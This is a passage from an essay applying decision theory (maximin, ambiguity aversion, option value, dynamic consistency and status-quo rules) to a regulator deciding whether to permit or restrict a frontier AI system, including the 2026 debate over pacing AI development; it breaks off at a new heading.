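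Rawls's condition about probabilities fits AI's long-term future better than it fits a single system that experts have examined. Sunstein distinguishes "pure" uncertainty, in which nobody can say anything useful about a probability, from "bounded" uncertainty, in which the probability lies somewhere within a known range. He considers pure uncertainty rare in regulation, and for bounded uncertainty he recommends breakeven analysis. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, an agency can adopt it without knowing more. The running example involves bounded uncertainty, and at k = 1 breakeven analysis settles it in favour of permission, though at k = 3 it does not. Published estimates of the danger from AI as a whole range from effectively zero to 99%, which is much closer to pure uncertainty.

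A broad restriction on AI fails the condition about gains. Sunstein points out that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Popular arguments for caution often overlook this. *'I told you so' will be too late when it comes to AI*, a September 2026 column in the Irish Times, calls slower development rational because the risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain, but it doesn't consider how much people would lose by waiting.

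Maximin may not be needed when the losses from caution are small. Suppose restriction meant a loss of 1 unit instead of 20. At k = 3 the threshold would fall to about 0.03%, and the regulator would restrict the system whichever adviser she believed. Sunstein calls this the problem of triviality, since everyone would pay $1 to remove an unknown chance of disaster. Maximin makes a difference only when the probability might be below even that threshold or when the losses from caution are large, and Rawls's defence does not cover the second case.

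Extinction clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes. But restricting AI might also lead to outcomes that people could hardly accept, and a regulator using maximin would then have to compare those outcomes with extinction.

Tokson's proposal is milder than his maximin rule. He welcomed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of frontier models, as a small step in the right direction. Maximin would favor a ban over basic requirements that left any chance of catastrophe, unless the ban could lead to something just as bad. The modest bill is easier to defend because it would have imposed a smaller burden than a ban.

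Sunstein rejects the common complaint that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion, because that complaint depends on the probabilities being known. He worries more about the rule's cost. A society facing 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability might spend everything on them and have nothing left for serious dangers that were 90% likely. Yet he also concludes that strong protection is reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting would be imprudent. If that leads to too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". This is hard to reconcile with his worry about cost, since excessive precautions can also harm people.

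Rawls's conditions therefore support maximin when a catastrophe is realistic, even rough probabilities are missing, and protecting against it gives up little. They do not support restricting the system in the running example, because the regulator there has a range of probabilities and 20 units at stake.

### What officials owe the people at risk

A regulator takes risks for other people, whereas someone who bets on Ellsberg's urns risks only her own money, so the regulator should be able to justify her choice to each person affected. If the most worried adviser is right, permitting the system exposes the public to an expected loss of 30 units. The victims of a catastrophe could complain that she had heard a correct warning and given it less weight because of two mistaken reassurances. Those who go without the system's benefits could complain too, but they would usually have lost less. A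 public body may therefore give extra weight to the estimates under which people would do worst.

The public's own attitudes may also support some ambiguity aversion. Experiments since Ellsberg's informal survey suggest that aversion and indifference to ambiguity are both common, while few people seek it out. If a regulator has to choose one attitude for everyone, mild aversion looks like a reasonable compromise.

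But people who lose the benefits can have equally serious claims. If the forgone 20 units include medicines, some patients will die without them, and each loses as much as someone who dies in a catastrophe. If the least worried adviser is right, these patients could complain that the regulator gave up 20 units to avoid an expected loss of 3. A catastrophe would kill far more people, but the harm L already accounts for the number of deaths.

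Fairness also supports ambiguity aversion less than it seems to. When a developer makes the profit and the public bears the danger, the public has a good complaint, but it would be just as good if everyone knew that the probability of catastrophe was 1%. If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be worse off than anybody else, so a special concern for the worst off would not favour any group. Using the average credence still takes the victims into account, since the most worried adviser's estimate has a third of the weight but accounts for 71% of the expected loss.

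The duty to justify a risk may therefore depend more on severity than on ambiguity. Buchak's case for presuming caution when choosing for other people holds even when everyone knows the probabilities. She notes that differences in attitude to risk matter most for a single gamble with very unequal outcomes, because a long series of similar gambles tends to even out. In a later paper, *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (Buchak 2023), she considers both ambiguity aversion and this kind of risk-avoidance as foundations for precaution, and prefers risk-avoidance. A regulator who agreed would put her concern for the victims into the severity weight, which she has already fixed at 3.

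The remaining arguments give some support for a mild premium on the public's behalf, but none for maximin, which would ignore the patients' claims. A mild premium may not change the decision. The regulator still permits the system under the α-maxmin rule with α = 0.6, which leans modestly towards the worst estimate.

### Caution as a habit

A regulator might also accept that an ideal reasoner would use single probabilities but doubt that her agency can reason that way. Its staff can't work through every possibility, and people tend to make overconfident forecasts. Much of the agency's information also comes from developers, who know more about their systems than it does and gain from approval. A habit of avoiding options with unknown probabilities could protect the agency against its own errors and developers' selective reporting.

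So8res illustrates the second danger with a tennis match between Anabel and Zara, adapted from the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin. A spectator knows that one player is much better than the other, but not which, so even odds on Zara seem fair. If a bookie offers those odds, however, he may know who is better, so his offer is evidence that Zara will lose. A developer who decides which systems to submit and which test results to publish is in a similar position to the bookie.

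So8res does not think this justifies ambiguity aversion, because someone with a single credence can be just as suspicious, lower her credence that Zara will win, and refuse the bet. He attributes much apparent ambiguity aversion to suspicion, ordinary risk aversion and a dislike of losses, and regards whatever remains in humans as a bias. The regulator can likewise include her suspicion in her estimate. If she thinks selective evidence has made her advisers' average too low, raising it by 43%, from 0.47% to 0.67%, is enough to reach the threshold. She would be updating her credence without adding a premium for ambiguity.

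The reply is that she may not know how much to raise it. A fixed safety margin is easier for officials to apply, easier for courts to check, and harder for developers to argue down case by case. An imperfect reasoner can do worse by copying one part of an ideal calculation than by following a simple rule designed for her weaknesses.

But opponents can also exploit cautious habits. An established company could delay a rival's product by publicising an alarming estimate that nobody can refute. A standing margin should therefore depend on how wrong past estimates were, and shrink as estimates improve. If earlier estimates had averaged two thirds of the true probability, for example, the regulator could multiply new estimates by 1.5. That would raise the expected loss from 14 units to 21, and she would restrict the system. Catastrophes have no such record, so she would have to rely on smaller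 incidents and on how well developers' tests had predicted them.

Of the four arguments, this one gives the most practical support to a mild premium. It supports the premium as a rule of thumb, but only while an agency can't correct its estimates directly. It doesn't support maximin, which responds the same way to slight and enormous errors. Some critics also doubt that a cautious agency could follow its rule consistently as it revises its views.

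### Can a precautionary rule be consistent?

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson published two results showing that formal versions of the precautionary principle conflict with other plausible criteria. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extends both results to cases in which people can't compare all the probabilities or all the outcomes.

Under one rule, a regulator should reject whichever of two options is more likely to lead to a catastrophe. If both are equally likely to do so, the regulator should not reject either in favour of the other. Peterson shows that this rule conflicts with "covariance", the principle that, other things being equal, an option improves when a bad outcome becomes less likely.

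Suppose two systems each have a 1% chance of catastrophe. System A has a 0.9% chance of killing a million people and a 0.1% chance of killing a billion. System B has a 0.1% chance of killing a million and a 0.9% chance of killing a billion. The precautionary rule permits either system, but covariance requires the regulator to choose A. The conflict comes from the part of the rule about equal probabilities, which treats all catastrophes alike. Defenders of precaution can drop that part, and Stewart concedes that they might want to.

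The other result uses a weaker rule, which rules out an option only if it is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to cause a comparable catastrophe, and neither chance is negligible. The rule conflicts with what Peterson calls an Archimedean condition, the idea that better prospects can sometimes make up for a higher chance of catastrophe. Suppose 0.3% counts as sufficiently more likely than 0.1%. The rule then forbids the regulator from choosing a system with a 0.3% chance of catastrophe over one with a 0.1% chance, even if the riskier system is far more likely to cure cancer. Stewart shows that accepting even one such exception contradicts the rule.

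Peterson's original version assumed that people could rank all the options and that a gain could exactly offset an increase in danger. In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, the philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem objects that fatal and non-fatal outcomes may not be comparable. The philosopher Daniel Steel objects that any choice of the exact offset would be arbitrary. Stewart's version avoids both assumptions by referring only to which options are acceptable. It still needs a line between catastrophic and other outcomes, and comparisons of likelihood where the rule applies.

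The result becomes less surprising as its assumptions get weaker. One principle never allows a sufficiently greater chance of catastrophe, and the other sometimes does. A strict defender of precaution can consistently reject the second principle, but must then hold that no improvement in the chance of a cure could justify the extra danger. A regulator who gives any weight to benefits therefore has a good reason to reject the precautionary rule.

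Most ambiguity-averse rules allow such exceptions and so escape the second result. Under maxmin expected utility, for example, the regulator would permit the system if its benefits rose from 20 units to 31, because they would then exceed the worst expected loss of 30. Maximin conflicts with covariance because it is indifferent between Systems A and B, which have the same worst outcome. The results do not affect readings of precaution as a standard of evidence or as a procedure, such as reversing the burden of proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists these readings alongside decision rules. In *Environmental Risk Analysis*, Sprenger rejects purely decision-theoretic readings and argues that precaution requires robustness in the scientific models as well as in the decision.

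Stewart offers a way to combine trade-offs with precaution. The regulator first applies what Mogensen and Thorstad call the Liberal rule, keeping only options that are best under at least one estimate, and then chooses among these by maxmin expected utility. In the running example, both options pass the first stage and restriction is chosen at the second. Restriction passes the first stage only because of the most worried adviser's estimate, and the same estimate determines the choice at the second, so with disagreement this wide the rule gives the same answer as maxmin expected utility alone.

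## Learning, irreversibility and consistency over time

So far, the regulator has had to make a permanent decision immediately. If better evidence is coming, she can also restrict the system for now and decide later. If she could not undo a release, delay can be the best choice even if she has no aversion to ambiguity and maximises expected utility using the average credence.

### Option value

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more evidence arrives. Suppose a free and immediate study would reveal which of the three advisers is right. With the severity weight at 3, the regulator would permit the system if its expected loss were 3 or 9 units. If it were 30, she would restrict the system and lose 20. If each adviser is equally likely to be right, she expects to lose (3 + 9 + 20)/3, or about 10.7 units, with the study. She expects to lose 14 if she permits the system now,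 so the study is worth about 3.3 units. All of this value comes from the one case in three in which the study changes her decision and reduces her loss by 10 units.

Real studies take time, so suppose that the study takes one year and that the 20 units of benefit and the danger both build up evenly over ten years. If the regulator restricts the system for that year and then decides, she loses 11.6 units on average, which is still less than the 14 she would lose with a permanent release. Waiting remains better as long as the study takes less than about 3.6 years.

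The answer changes if she can withdraw the system. If she permits it now and withdraws it if the study supports her most worried adviser, she loses only 11 units on average. A year of exposure loses her 1.4 units in expectation and a year of delay loses her 2, so she does better by permitting the system while the study runs. Some releases can't be withdrawn, though. For example, a developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot recall the copies.

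Option value therefore gives an ordinary expected-utility maximiser a reason to restrict the system temporarily, even though she would permit it if she had to make a final decision now. This reason applies only while the results of a study are pending. It is also separate from ambiguity aversion, so a regulator who adds an ambiguity premium because "we will know more soon" has counted the option value twice.

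### Learning while waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one, such as generative AI, whose productivity grows faster but which may turn out to have disastrous uses. If disaster strikes, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how powerful the technology has become, and some sectors cannot switch back. Their example is schools, which may be unable to remove chatbots even after finding that they harm learning.

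The planner begins with a 20% probability that a disaster is coming. If one is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, so every quiet year is good news. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. A sector should switch when

extra output this year > μ × a × η × D.

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, a is the yearly rate at which it would arrive (5%), and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back (50%). D is the present value of what the sector would lose if it could not switch back, including the old technology's output and any damage beyond what the new technology produces.

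In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the old technology grows by 2% a year. If the new one grows by 2.6%, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt it fully, slowly at first and then faster. If it grows by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption should be slower when the technology grows faster because the possible damage grows too. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of the total benefit.

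In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner is risk-neutral and uses a single probability, so all her caution comes from irreversibility and the prospect of learning. Private firms would adopt the technology faster than she would, because they ignore part of the damage they might do to others. In the model, a government could improve on this outcome by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

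The length of the delay depends on generous assumptions. The new technology starts no better than the old one, and at 2.6% growth it is only about 13% more productive after 20 years, so waiting sacrifices little output at first. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% starting probability by doubling a survey's median estimate of existential risk, to allow for lesser harms. They admit that nobody has good estimates of these quantities.

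The most important assumption is that evidence arrives at the same rate no matter how few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is in general use. That seems reasonable for harms that researchers can study in a laboratory, but less so for harms that appear only when millions of people use a system.

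### Learning through use

The economist Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that a planner can learn whether AI is harmful only if some of the economy adopts it. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it.

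Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 unit per period at full adoption and, if harmful, does 5 units of damage. The planner values the second period at 90% of the first. If she could never learn, she would adopt AI when the probability of harm was below 20%. If she can learn from use and reverse her decision, she should adopt it fully at any probability up to about 32%. At 25%, for example, she expects to lose 0.25 units in the first period, but the 75% chance that AI is safe adds about 0.68 units in the second, and she can stop if it proves harmful.

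A planner who can learn but cannot reverse adoption should adopt fully only when the probability of harm is below about 12%. Between about 12% and 23% she should adopt partially, and at 20% the best share is one half. Above about 23% she should not start. Some formulas in Gans's January 2024 draft contain slips, but these figures follow from its stated assumptions. Compared with a planner who cannot learn, she is more cautious when fairly optimistic about AI and bolder when slightly pessimistic.

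Gans also considers a version of his model in which evidence comes from the laboratory, as it does in Acemoglu and Lensman's. The table shows how the chance to learn changes adoption in the first period. An "optimistic" planner is one who would adopt AI even if she could not learn.

| Source of evidence | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Faster | Slower if optimistic; faster or unchanged if pessimistic |
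| Laboratory | No change | Slower if optimistic; no change if pessimistic |

The appropriate model depends on the type of harm. Gans is mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which tend to appear in many small instances. He warns that laboratory tests can miss how people respond to a technology, as when a social media algorithm looks harmless in the short term but changes behaviour more widely.

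The regulator learns much less about a rare catastrophe from a system's use. Suppose she gives her three advisers equal weight and permits one system, and no catastrophe follows. Her most worried adviser had put the chance of this outcome at 99%, and her least worried adviser at 99.9%, so she should lower the most worried adviser's weight only from 33.3% to 33.2%. If the advisers had underestimated the risk, she might learn this from the catastrophe itself. Use gives her good evidence only if smaller incidents would occur first as warnings. She could look for them in a limited release, but only if she could still end it.

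### What the study is worth under ambiguity aversion

People who dislike unknown probabilities will pay the most to learn them under some ambiguity-averse rules, but not under maxmin expected utility, which judges each option by the least favourable estimate. The table shows the value of the free and immediate study discussed earlier under each rule.

| Rule | Loss without the study | Loss with the study | Value of the study |
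|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, average credence | 14 (permit) | 10.7 | 3.3 |
| Smooth model, λ = 0.05 | 17.5 (permit) | 11.9 | 5.6 |
| Smooth model, λ = 0.087 | 20 (indifferent) | 12.9 | 7.1 |
| Smooth model, λ = 0.2 | 20 (restrict) | 15.2 | 4.8 |
| Maxmin expected utility | 20 (restrict) | 20 | 0 |

Under maxmin expected utility, the regulator restricts the system and loses 20 units. If she runs the study first, the worst case is that it supports her most worried adviser, and she then restricts the system and loses the same 20 units. She would therefore refuse to run the study if it meant losing even 0.1 units more. This is a serious fault in a rule for regulators. It gives them no reason to fund the research that could end a restriction, so a pause they meant to be temporary could last indefinitely.

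The fault comes partly from allowing the most worried adviser a weight of 100%. Suppose the regulator would instead give that adviser at most 75% and divide the rest equally among the others. She would still restrict the system without the study, but the study would lower her worst expected loss to 16.5 units, so it would be worth 3.5 units.

Under the smooth ambiguity model, a moderately averse regulator values the study more than an expected-utility maximiser does. Permitting the system without the study worries her because the expected loss might be 30, and the study removes that possibility. The study is most valuable to her when she is otherwise indifferent between permitting and restricting the system. As her aversion increases beyond that point, she puts more weight on the case in which the study confirms the need for restriction, and its value falls towards zero. A mild ambiguity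 premium is therefore compatible with valuing research highly, while the strictest form of caution is not.

### How learning can reverse a plan

After this study the regulator knows which adviser is right, so no ambiguity remains. Evidence that removes only part of the ambiguity can cause a different problem, as in Ellsberg's three-colour urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow.

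Suppose a bettor wins $10 if the ball is yellow. If it is not, she can still win $10 by correctly naming its colour, red or blue. If she decides in advance by maxmin expected utility, she plans to name blue, because she then wins with any ball that isn't red, a two-thirds chance whatever the mix. Planning to name red could leave her with only a one-third chance, because there may be no yellow balls.

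Someone now draws a ball and tells her it is not yellow. The chance that it is red is at least one third, which is the chance if all 60 unknown balls are blue. The chance that it is blue could be zero, if all 60 are yellow. Judging each bet by its worst case, she switches to red. Before the news, a shortage of blue balls would not have hurt her plan, because it would have meant more yellow ones, but now yellow is ruled out. This kind of reversal is called dynamic inconsistency.

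A regulator could face the same situation. Suppose an AI model has exactly one of three flaws. The first has a probability of one third, and the other two share the remaining two thirds in unknown proportions. Routine procedures catch the third flaw, and the regulator can add only one more safeguard, against either the first or the second. She plans to guard against the second, because this gives a two-thirds chance of protection whatever the proportions. If a test then rules out the third flaw, she will switch to guarding against the first.

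If she foresees this before the test, she will want to cancel it, even though it is free, because by her rule it makes the public less safe. Without the test, she keeps to her plan and has a two-thirds chance of protection. With it, she will end up guarding against the first flaw, and the chance of protection, judged before the test, could be only one third.

### Al-Najjar and Weinstein's critique

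Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, take such results as evidence that ambiguity aversion is not rational, even if it looks sensible in a single choice. They expect people to be embarrassed by their ambiguity-averse choices once they see where those choices lead.

*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, a 2008 draft, considers a bettor who will change her mind. If she doesn't foresee the change, she can choose something that is worse in every case than another option she had. For example, she might pay a few cents for the right to name a colour later, intending to say blue, and then say red, although she could have had the bet on "red or yellow" for free. If she does foresee the change, she would pay up to $3.33 to stay ignorant.

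A bettor who forces herself to keep to her plan may also let sunk costs affect her choice, which economics students learn not to do. Suppose she has to pay if she wants the prize for yellow. If it costs $3, she buys it and plans to name blue. If it costs $4, she doesn't buy it and plans to name red. Once she knows that the ball isn't yellow, the prize is irrelevant and any money she spent on it is gone, but whether she bought it still determines which colour she names.

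Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people prefer known odds out of a habit that is useful when someone else could rig the unknown odds, but that people misapply to a fair urn. On this account, a regulator who suspects developers of selecting the evidence should adjust her estimates, as a bettor should when a bookie offers a bet.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that a theory of choice can have at most two of three attractive features: it allows every attitude to ambiguity, people always carry out their plans, and each choice depends only on what can still happen. Expected utility keeps the last two by excluding ambiguity aversion. He considers it equally legitimate to give up one of the others instead, and regards Al-Najjar and Weinstein's embarrassment as a matter of taste.

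He also argues that the bettor prefers ignorance because she has no other way to hold herself to blue, not because she dislikes information. If she could commit herself, free information would never hurt her, because she could always ignore it. This explains her behaviour well, but it makes the ability to commit very important, and regulators often have little of it.

### When a regulator cannot bind her successors

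A different official may be in office when the test results arrive, and a later government can usually repeal the regulator's rules. Successors with different values would be a problem under any decision rule. The urn example shows that an ambiguity-averse regulator can have trouble even with a successor who shares her values, evidence and decision rule. The remedies differ in what they require of the regulator and her successor.

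One remedy is to restrict the credal set. Epstein and Schneider (2003) show that maxmin expected utility avoids reversals if the set is "rectangular" and the decision maker updates each estimate in it separately. A set is rectangular if any estimate of how likely some news is can go with any estimate of what would follow from that news. The bettor's set doesn't qualify. If there are no blue balls, there is a one-third chance that the ball is not yellow. If there are no yellow balls, a ball that isn't yellow has a one-third chance of being red. Multiplying these two figures gives red a probability of one ninth, but she knows it is one third.

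She could make the set rectangular by adding that estimate and all the other combinations, some of which make red certain. She would then plan to name red from the start and never change her mind. A regulator who did the same with the three flaws wouldn't need to bind a successor who accepted the enlarged set. But she would give up the guaranteed two-thirds chance of protection because of estimates she knew to be false.

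She would also need to know in advance what kind of evidence was coming. If the news were only whether the ball was red, the original set would already be rectangular. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should not work only for convenient kinds of news. Regulators have little control over which test, leak or accident comes first. The smooth model has the same difficulty because it needs a similar condition, which Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) derive in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*.

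Another remedy is to commit to the original plan. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, propose rules that do this by updating only some of the estimates. When the bettor learns that the ball isn't yellow, she discards every estimate that puts fewer than 15 blue balls in the urn. Blue then does as well as red in the worst case, so she can keep to her plan. She discards those estimates because they would lead her to abandon the plan, not because anything she has learned counts against them in particular.

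A successor has little reason to follow her predecessor's plan when it requires her to discard credible warnings or reassurances. If she did follow it, two agencies with identical evidence could have to act differently because of their histories, which would be hard to defend in court. A legislature could instead write the response to each test result into law, and speed limits on AI development would need similar backing to stay consistent over time. But a law that is hard to repeal also binds successors when unexpected evidence arrives.

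The regulator could also accept that her successor will switch, and choose the best plan among those that the successor will actually follow. Siniscalchi favours this approach. It suits her position best because it requires no power over later officials, but she may give up information by cancelling the safety test, or flexibility by making an irreversible decision before her successor takes office. He points out that the size of the loss varies. In one of his examples, the lack of commitment exactly cancels the value of useful information, while in another some of that value remains.

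Al-Najjar and Weinstein doubt that anyone should plan around such a conflict. A smoker may sensibly flush away her cigarettes because she can't argue herself out of the craving, but a decision maker can change how she thinks about uncertainty. Siniscalchi answers that theorists should accept preferences that people have reflected on and kept. This defence is stronger for an individual than for a public agency, whose officials chose its decision rule and can replace it. If the rule required them to cancel a free safety test, they would have good reason to replace it.

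## When restricting AI also carries uncertain dangers

The example so far has assumed that restricting the system gives the regulator a loss of exactly 20 units and removes the danger completely. A real restriction might leave some of the danger in place or create new dangers. A less careful developer, or another country, could build a similar system first. Patients could wait longer for drugs that AI would have helped to find. Security teams could lose a tool for finding software flaws while attackers obtain a similar one elsewhere. Nobody knows how likely these outcomes are either, so a regulator who dislikes ambiguity has reason to be wary of both restricting the system and allowing it.

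### The 2026 debate over pacing AI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* quotes his main argument, that if the industry gained even a year or two and spent it on making AI follow human aims, "we could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". But he also called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the United States and the world. President Trump rejected a slowdown because he thought it would let China catch up quickly, and Beijing dismissed the calls for one as fearmongering.

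Part of this dispute is about the size of the American lead over China. Alberto claims in the newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China is too far behind for pacing to threaten the West's position. If so, a pause shorter than the lead adds little danger, but an open-ended pause could eventually erase the lead.

In The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, goes beyond a slower pace and calls for an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium on frontier development. If every country complied, no rival could take the lead, but everyone would go without the benefits while the moratorium lasted. Compliance would depend on the same two governments that had just objected to something much milder.

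Companies could also slow down together, which would stop a less careful competitor from overtaking a careful one. Amodei wants exemptions from competition law so that companies can coordinate. Critics suspect the largest companies would use such arrangements to keep out smaller rivals. The Irish Times column takes the possibility of a "cosy cartel" seriously but still supports a slowdown, because society regulates banks, drug makers and nuclear plants despite similar suspicions. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposes an industry-wide slowdown. He argues that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe, and points out that Meta delayed one of its products without demanding that its rivals do the same.

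Microsoft's Satya Nadella supports pacing AI development for safety but also wants to spread AI's benefits faster, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* These aims are partly compatible, since hospitals and businesses could still make better use of existing models if new frontier models were limited. Pacing frontier development may therefore sacrifice fewer of AI's benefits than restricting AI in general.

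The regulator needs to know how much of the danger would remain after a restriction, which the surveys of AI researchers don't cover. She may therefore face even more ambiguity about restricting the system than about permitting it.

### How the worst case can favour permission

Let r be the probability of catastrophe if the regulator restricts the system. With the severity weight at 3, her expected loss from restricting is then

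20 + 3,000r.

Maxmin expected utility compares the highest credible loss from restricting with the highest credible loss from permitting, which is still 30. The two are equal when r is 10/3,000, or about 0.33%.

| Highest credible r | Worst expected loss from restricting | Worst expected loss from permitting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 30 | Restrict |
| 0.2% | 26 | 30 | Restrict |
| 0.33% | 30 | 30 | Either |
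| 1.5% | 65 | 30 | Permit |

Plausible assumptions can produce a figure of 1.5%. The most worried adviser puts the danger from this system at 1%. She might also think that restricting it would create a 75% chance of a rival building a similar system that is twice as dangerous, at 2%. Multiplying 75% by 2% gives 1.5%. Even a one-in-three chance of an equally dangerous rival system would bring her to the break-even point.

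The rule favours the option with the milder worst estimate, which may not be restriction. Uncertain benefits can also lead it to favour permission, because the highest estimate of a system's benefits sets the worst case for restricting it. If the regulator can't rule out that the system would bring more than 30 units of benefit, perhaps by speeding up a cure for a common cancer, maxmin expected utility permits it even if restriction would remove the whole danger. Climate regulators have a similar problem when they don't know what cutting emissions will cost.

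Maximin ignores probabilities, so its recommendation reverses even more easily. The worst outcome of permitting the system is a loss of 3,000 units. If a catastrophe is possible at all after a restriction, the worst outcome of restricting is a loss of 3,020, because society suffers the catastrophe and also gives up the benefits. Under maximin, the system should therefore be permitted, even if r is one in a trillion. Tokson uses maximin to argue for regulating AI, but the argument works only if regulation makes the worst outcome milder, not just less likely.

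This regulator would have permitted the system on the average credence, so the new danger only makes maxmin expected utility agree with the average. But ambiguity aversion can also block a restriction that the average supports. If restriction meant losing only 2 units of benefit, and one adviser put r at 1% while the other two put it at zero, the average expected loss would be 12 from restricting and 14 from permitting. The worst expected loss would be 32 from restricting and 30 from permitting, so a regulator using maxmin expected utility would permit the system even though restricting it has the lower average expected loss.

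The smooth ambiguity model also adds a premium to both options. At an aversion of λ = 0.087, the regulator was indifferent between permitting the system and a safe restriction. Suppose restriction again costs 20 units, two advisers think it leaves no danger, and the third puts r at 1.5%. The average expected loss from restricting is 35, but she treats it as equivalent to a certain loss of about 53. Permitting is still equivalent to a certain loss of 20.

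This gives the developer a new way to influence the decision, because under maxmin expected utility a single pessimistic expert on foreign competition can now get the system released, just as a single pessimistic expert on AI could once block it. The regulator should apply the same standard of evidence to both experts' claims, since a vague warning that China will win is no better a basis for a probability than a vague warning that AI will kill everyone.

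### Does strong precaution forbid every option?

Sunstein objects that when an activity and its restriction both carry dangers, the strong precautionary principle forbids both. For example, a country that gives up nuclear power to avoid an accident may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. Ethics Unwrapped applies the objection to AI, where restrictions could hold back vaccine development and research on protein structure.

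In the example, the regulator can't obey a rule against any option with a credible chance of catastrophe. The rule forbids permitting the system, because of the 1% estimate, and also forbids restricting it, because of the 1.5% estimate.

A defender of precaution can reply that a regulator should compare the options' worst cases instead of requiring each option to pass a test. Permitting the system has a worst expected loss of 30 and restricting it has one of 65, so the regulator permits it. This answers the charge of paralysis, since maxmin expected utility can rank any two options if the regulator can assign a credal set and utilities to them. But it gives up the automatic preference for regulation that attracts many people to the precautionary principle. It also requires estimates of the dangers of restriction, which a regulator worried about a new technology may never have asked for.

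The reply is less convincing for maximin, which in this case depends on the 20-unit difference between two catastrophes. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein suggests asking how much worse one worst case is than the other, and what choosing the milder one gives up. He compares an option whose outcomes range from −5 to 10 with one whose outcomes range from −6 to 15. Maximin selects the first. Even without probabilities, the second looks better if the extra unit of loss hardly matters and the extra 5 units of gain matter a lot, but the first looks better if the extra unit of loss is a matter of life and death.

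His conditions for using maximin resemble Gardiner's and include a large difference between the two worst cases. These conditions give maximin little support when both options could end in extinction. In that case, even a rough estimate of which option is more likely to cause extinction would help the regulator more than an exact comparison of the outcomes.

### What counts as the status quo

Sunstein thinks that strong precaution forbids everything, and that it seems to give clear advice only because people overlook some of the dangers. One cause is loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss more than one would like an equal gain. People usually measure losses from the status quo, so the harm a new technology might do feels like a loss, while the benefits they would miss without it feel like gains they never had. He also blames a mistaken belief that nature is benign and a habit of ignoring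 the wider effects of regulation.

Loss aversion can lead a regulator to opposite decisions from the same figures, depending on whether people already use the system. In the original example, where restriction is safe, suppose she uses the average credence but counts every loss from the status quo double. If nobody has released the system yet, permitting it offers a gain of 20 units and an expected loss of 14, which counts as 28, so she keeps it off the market. If people already use it, she leaves it on the market, because withdrawing it means losing 20 units, which counts as 40, to avoid an expected loss of 14.

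People disagree about what the status quo is for frontier AI. If it is the current technology, a more powerful model is the change that needs justification, but if it is the current freedom to build such models, a restriction is. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes the status quo as a race between a few unrestrained companies and calls it "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes", so in his view leaving things alone is also dangerous. He agrees with Amodei about the race but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially since Anthropic is currently winning.

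Decision theorists have a rule that makes the role of the status quo explicit. Under twofold conservative preferences, a decision maker abandons the status quo only if the new option's worst credible result is better than the status quo's best credible result. Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2022), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, state the condition with two credal sets. C is the set for judging the new option f, and D is the set for judging the status quo g. She switches from g to f only if

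min over p in C of EU(f, p) > max over p in D of EU(g, p).

The two sets can be the same, or C can be larger. Echenique and colleagues give the example of a new medical treatment that must meet a stricter standard than the existing treatment. The rule combines aversion to ambiguity about the new option with something like a taste for ambiguity about the old one, because it uses the most favourable estimate for the status quo.

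This is stricter than Bewley's rule, under which a decision-maker abandons the status quo when the new option is better under every estimate. To see the difference, suppose all three advisers accept the 75% chance of a rival and the doubled danger. Each then puts r at 1.5 times their own estimate for permitting the system.

| Adviser | Expected loss from permitting | Expected loss from restricting |
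|---|---|---|
| Least worried | 3 | 24.5 |
| Middle | 9 | 33.5 |
| Most worried | 30 | 65 |

Every adviser favours permission, so if restriction is the status quo, a regulator following Bewley's rule would lift it. Under the twofold rule, with all three estimates in both sets, the regulator would compare the largest loss from permitting, 30, with the smallest loss from restricting, 24.5, and keep the restriction. That comparison uses the most worried adviser's estimate for permission and the least worried adviser's for restriction, although the two estimates can't both be right.

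Echenique and colleagues present the rule as describing people who know the range of results each option could have but can't trace how the results of both options depend on the same underlying facts. A regulator might be in this position if separate teams of experts reported on the system and on foreign rivals without shared assumptions. But once she has the table above, the twofold rule makes her ignore what she knows. It would be a poor rule to adopt on purpose, and a legal presumption in favor of the status quo can have much the same effect.

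### Who has to prove what

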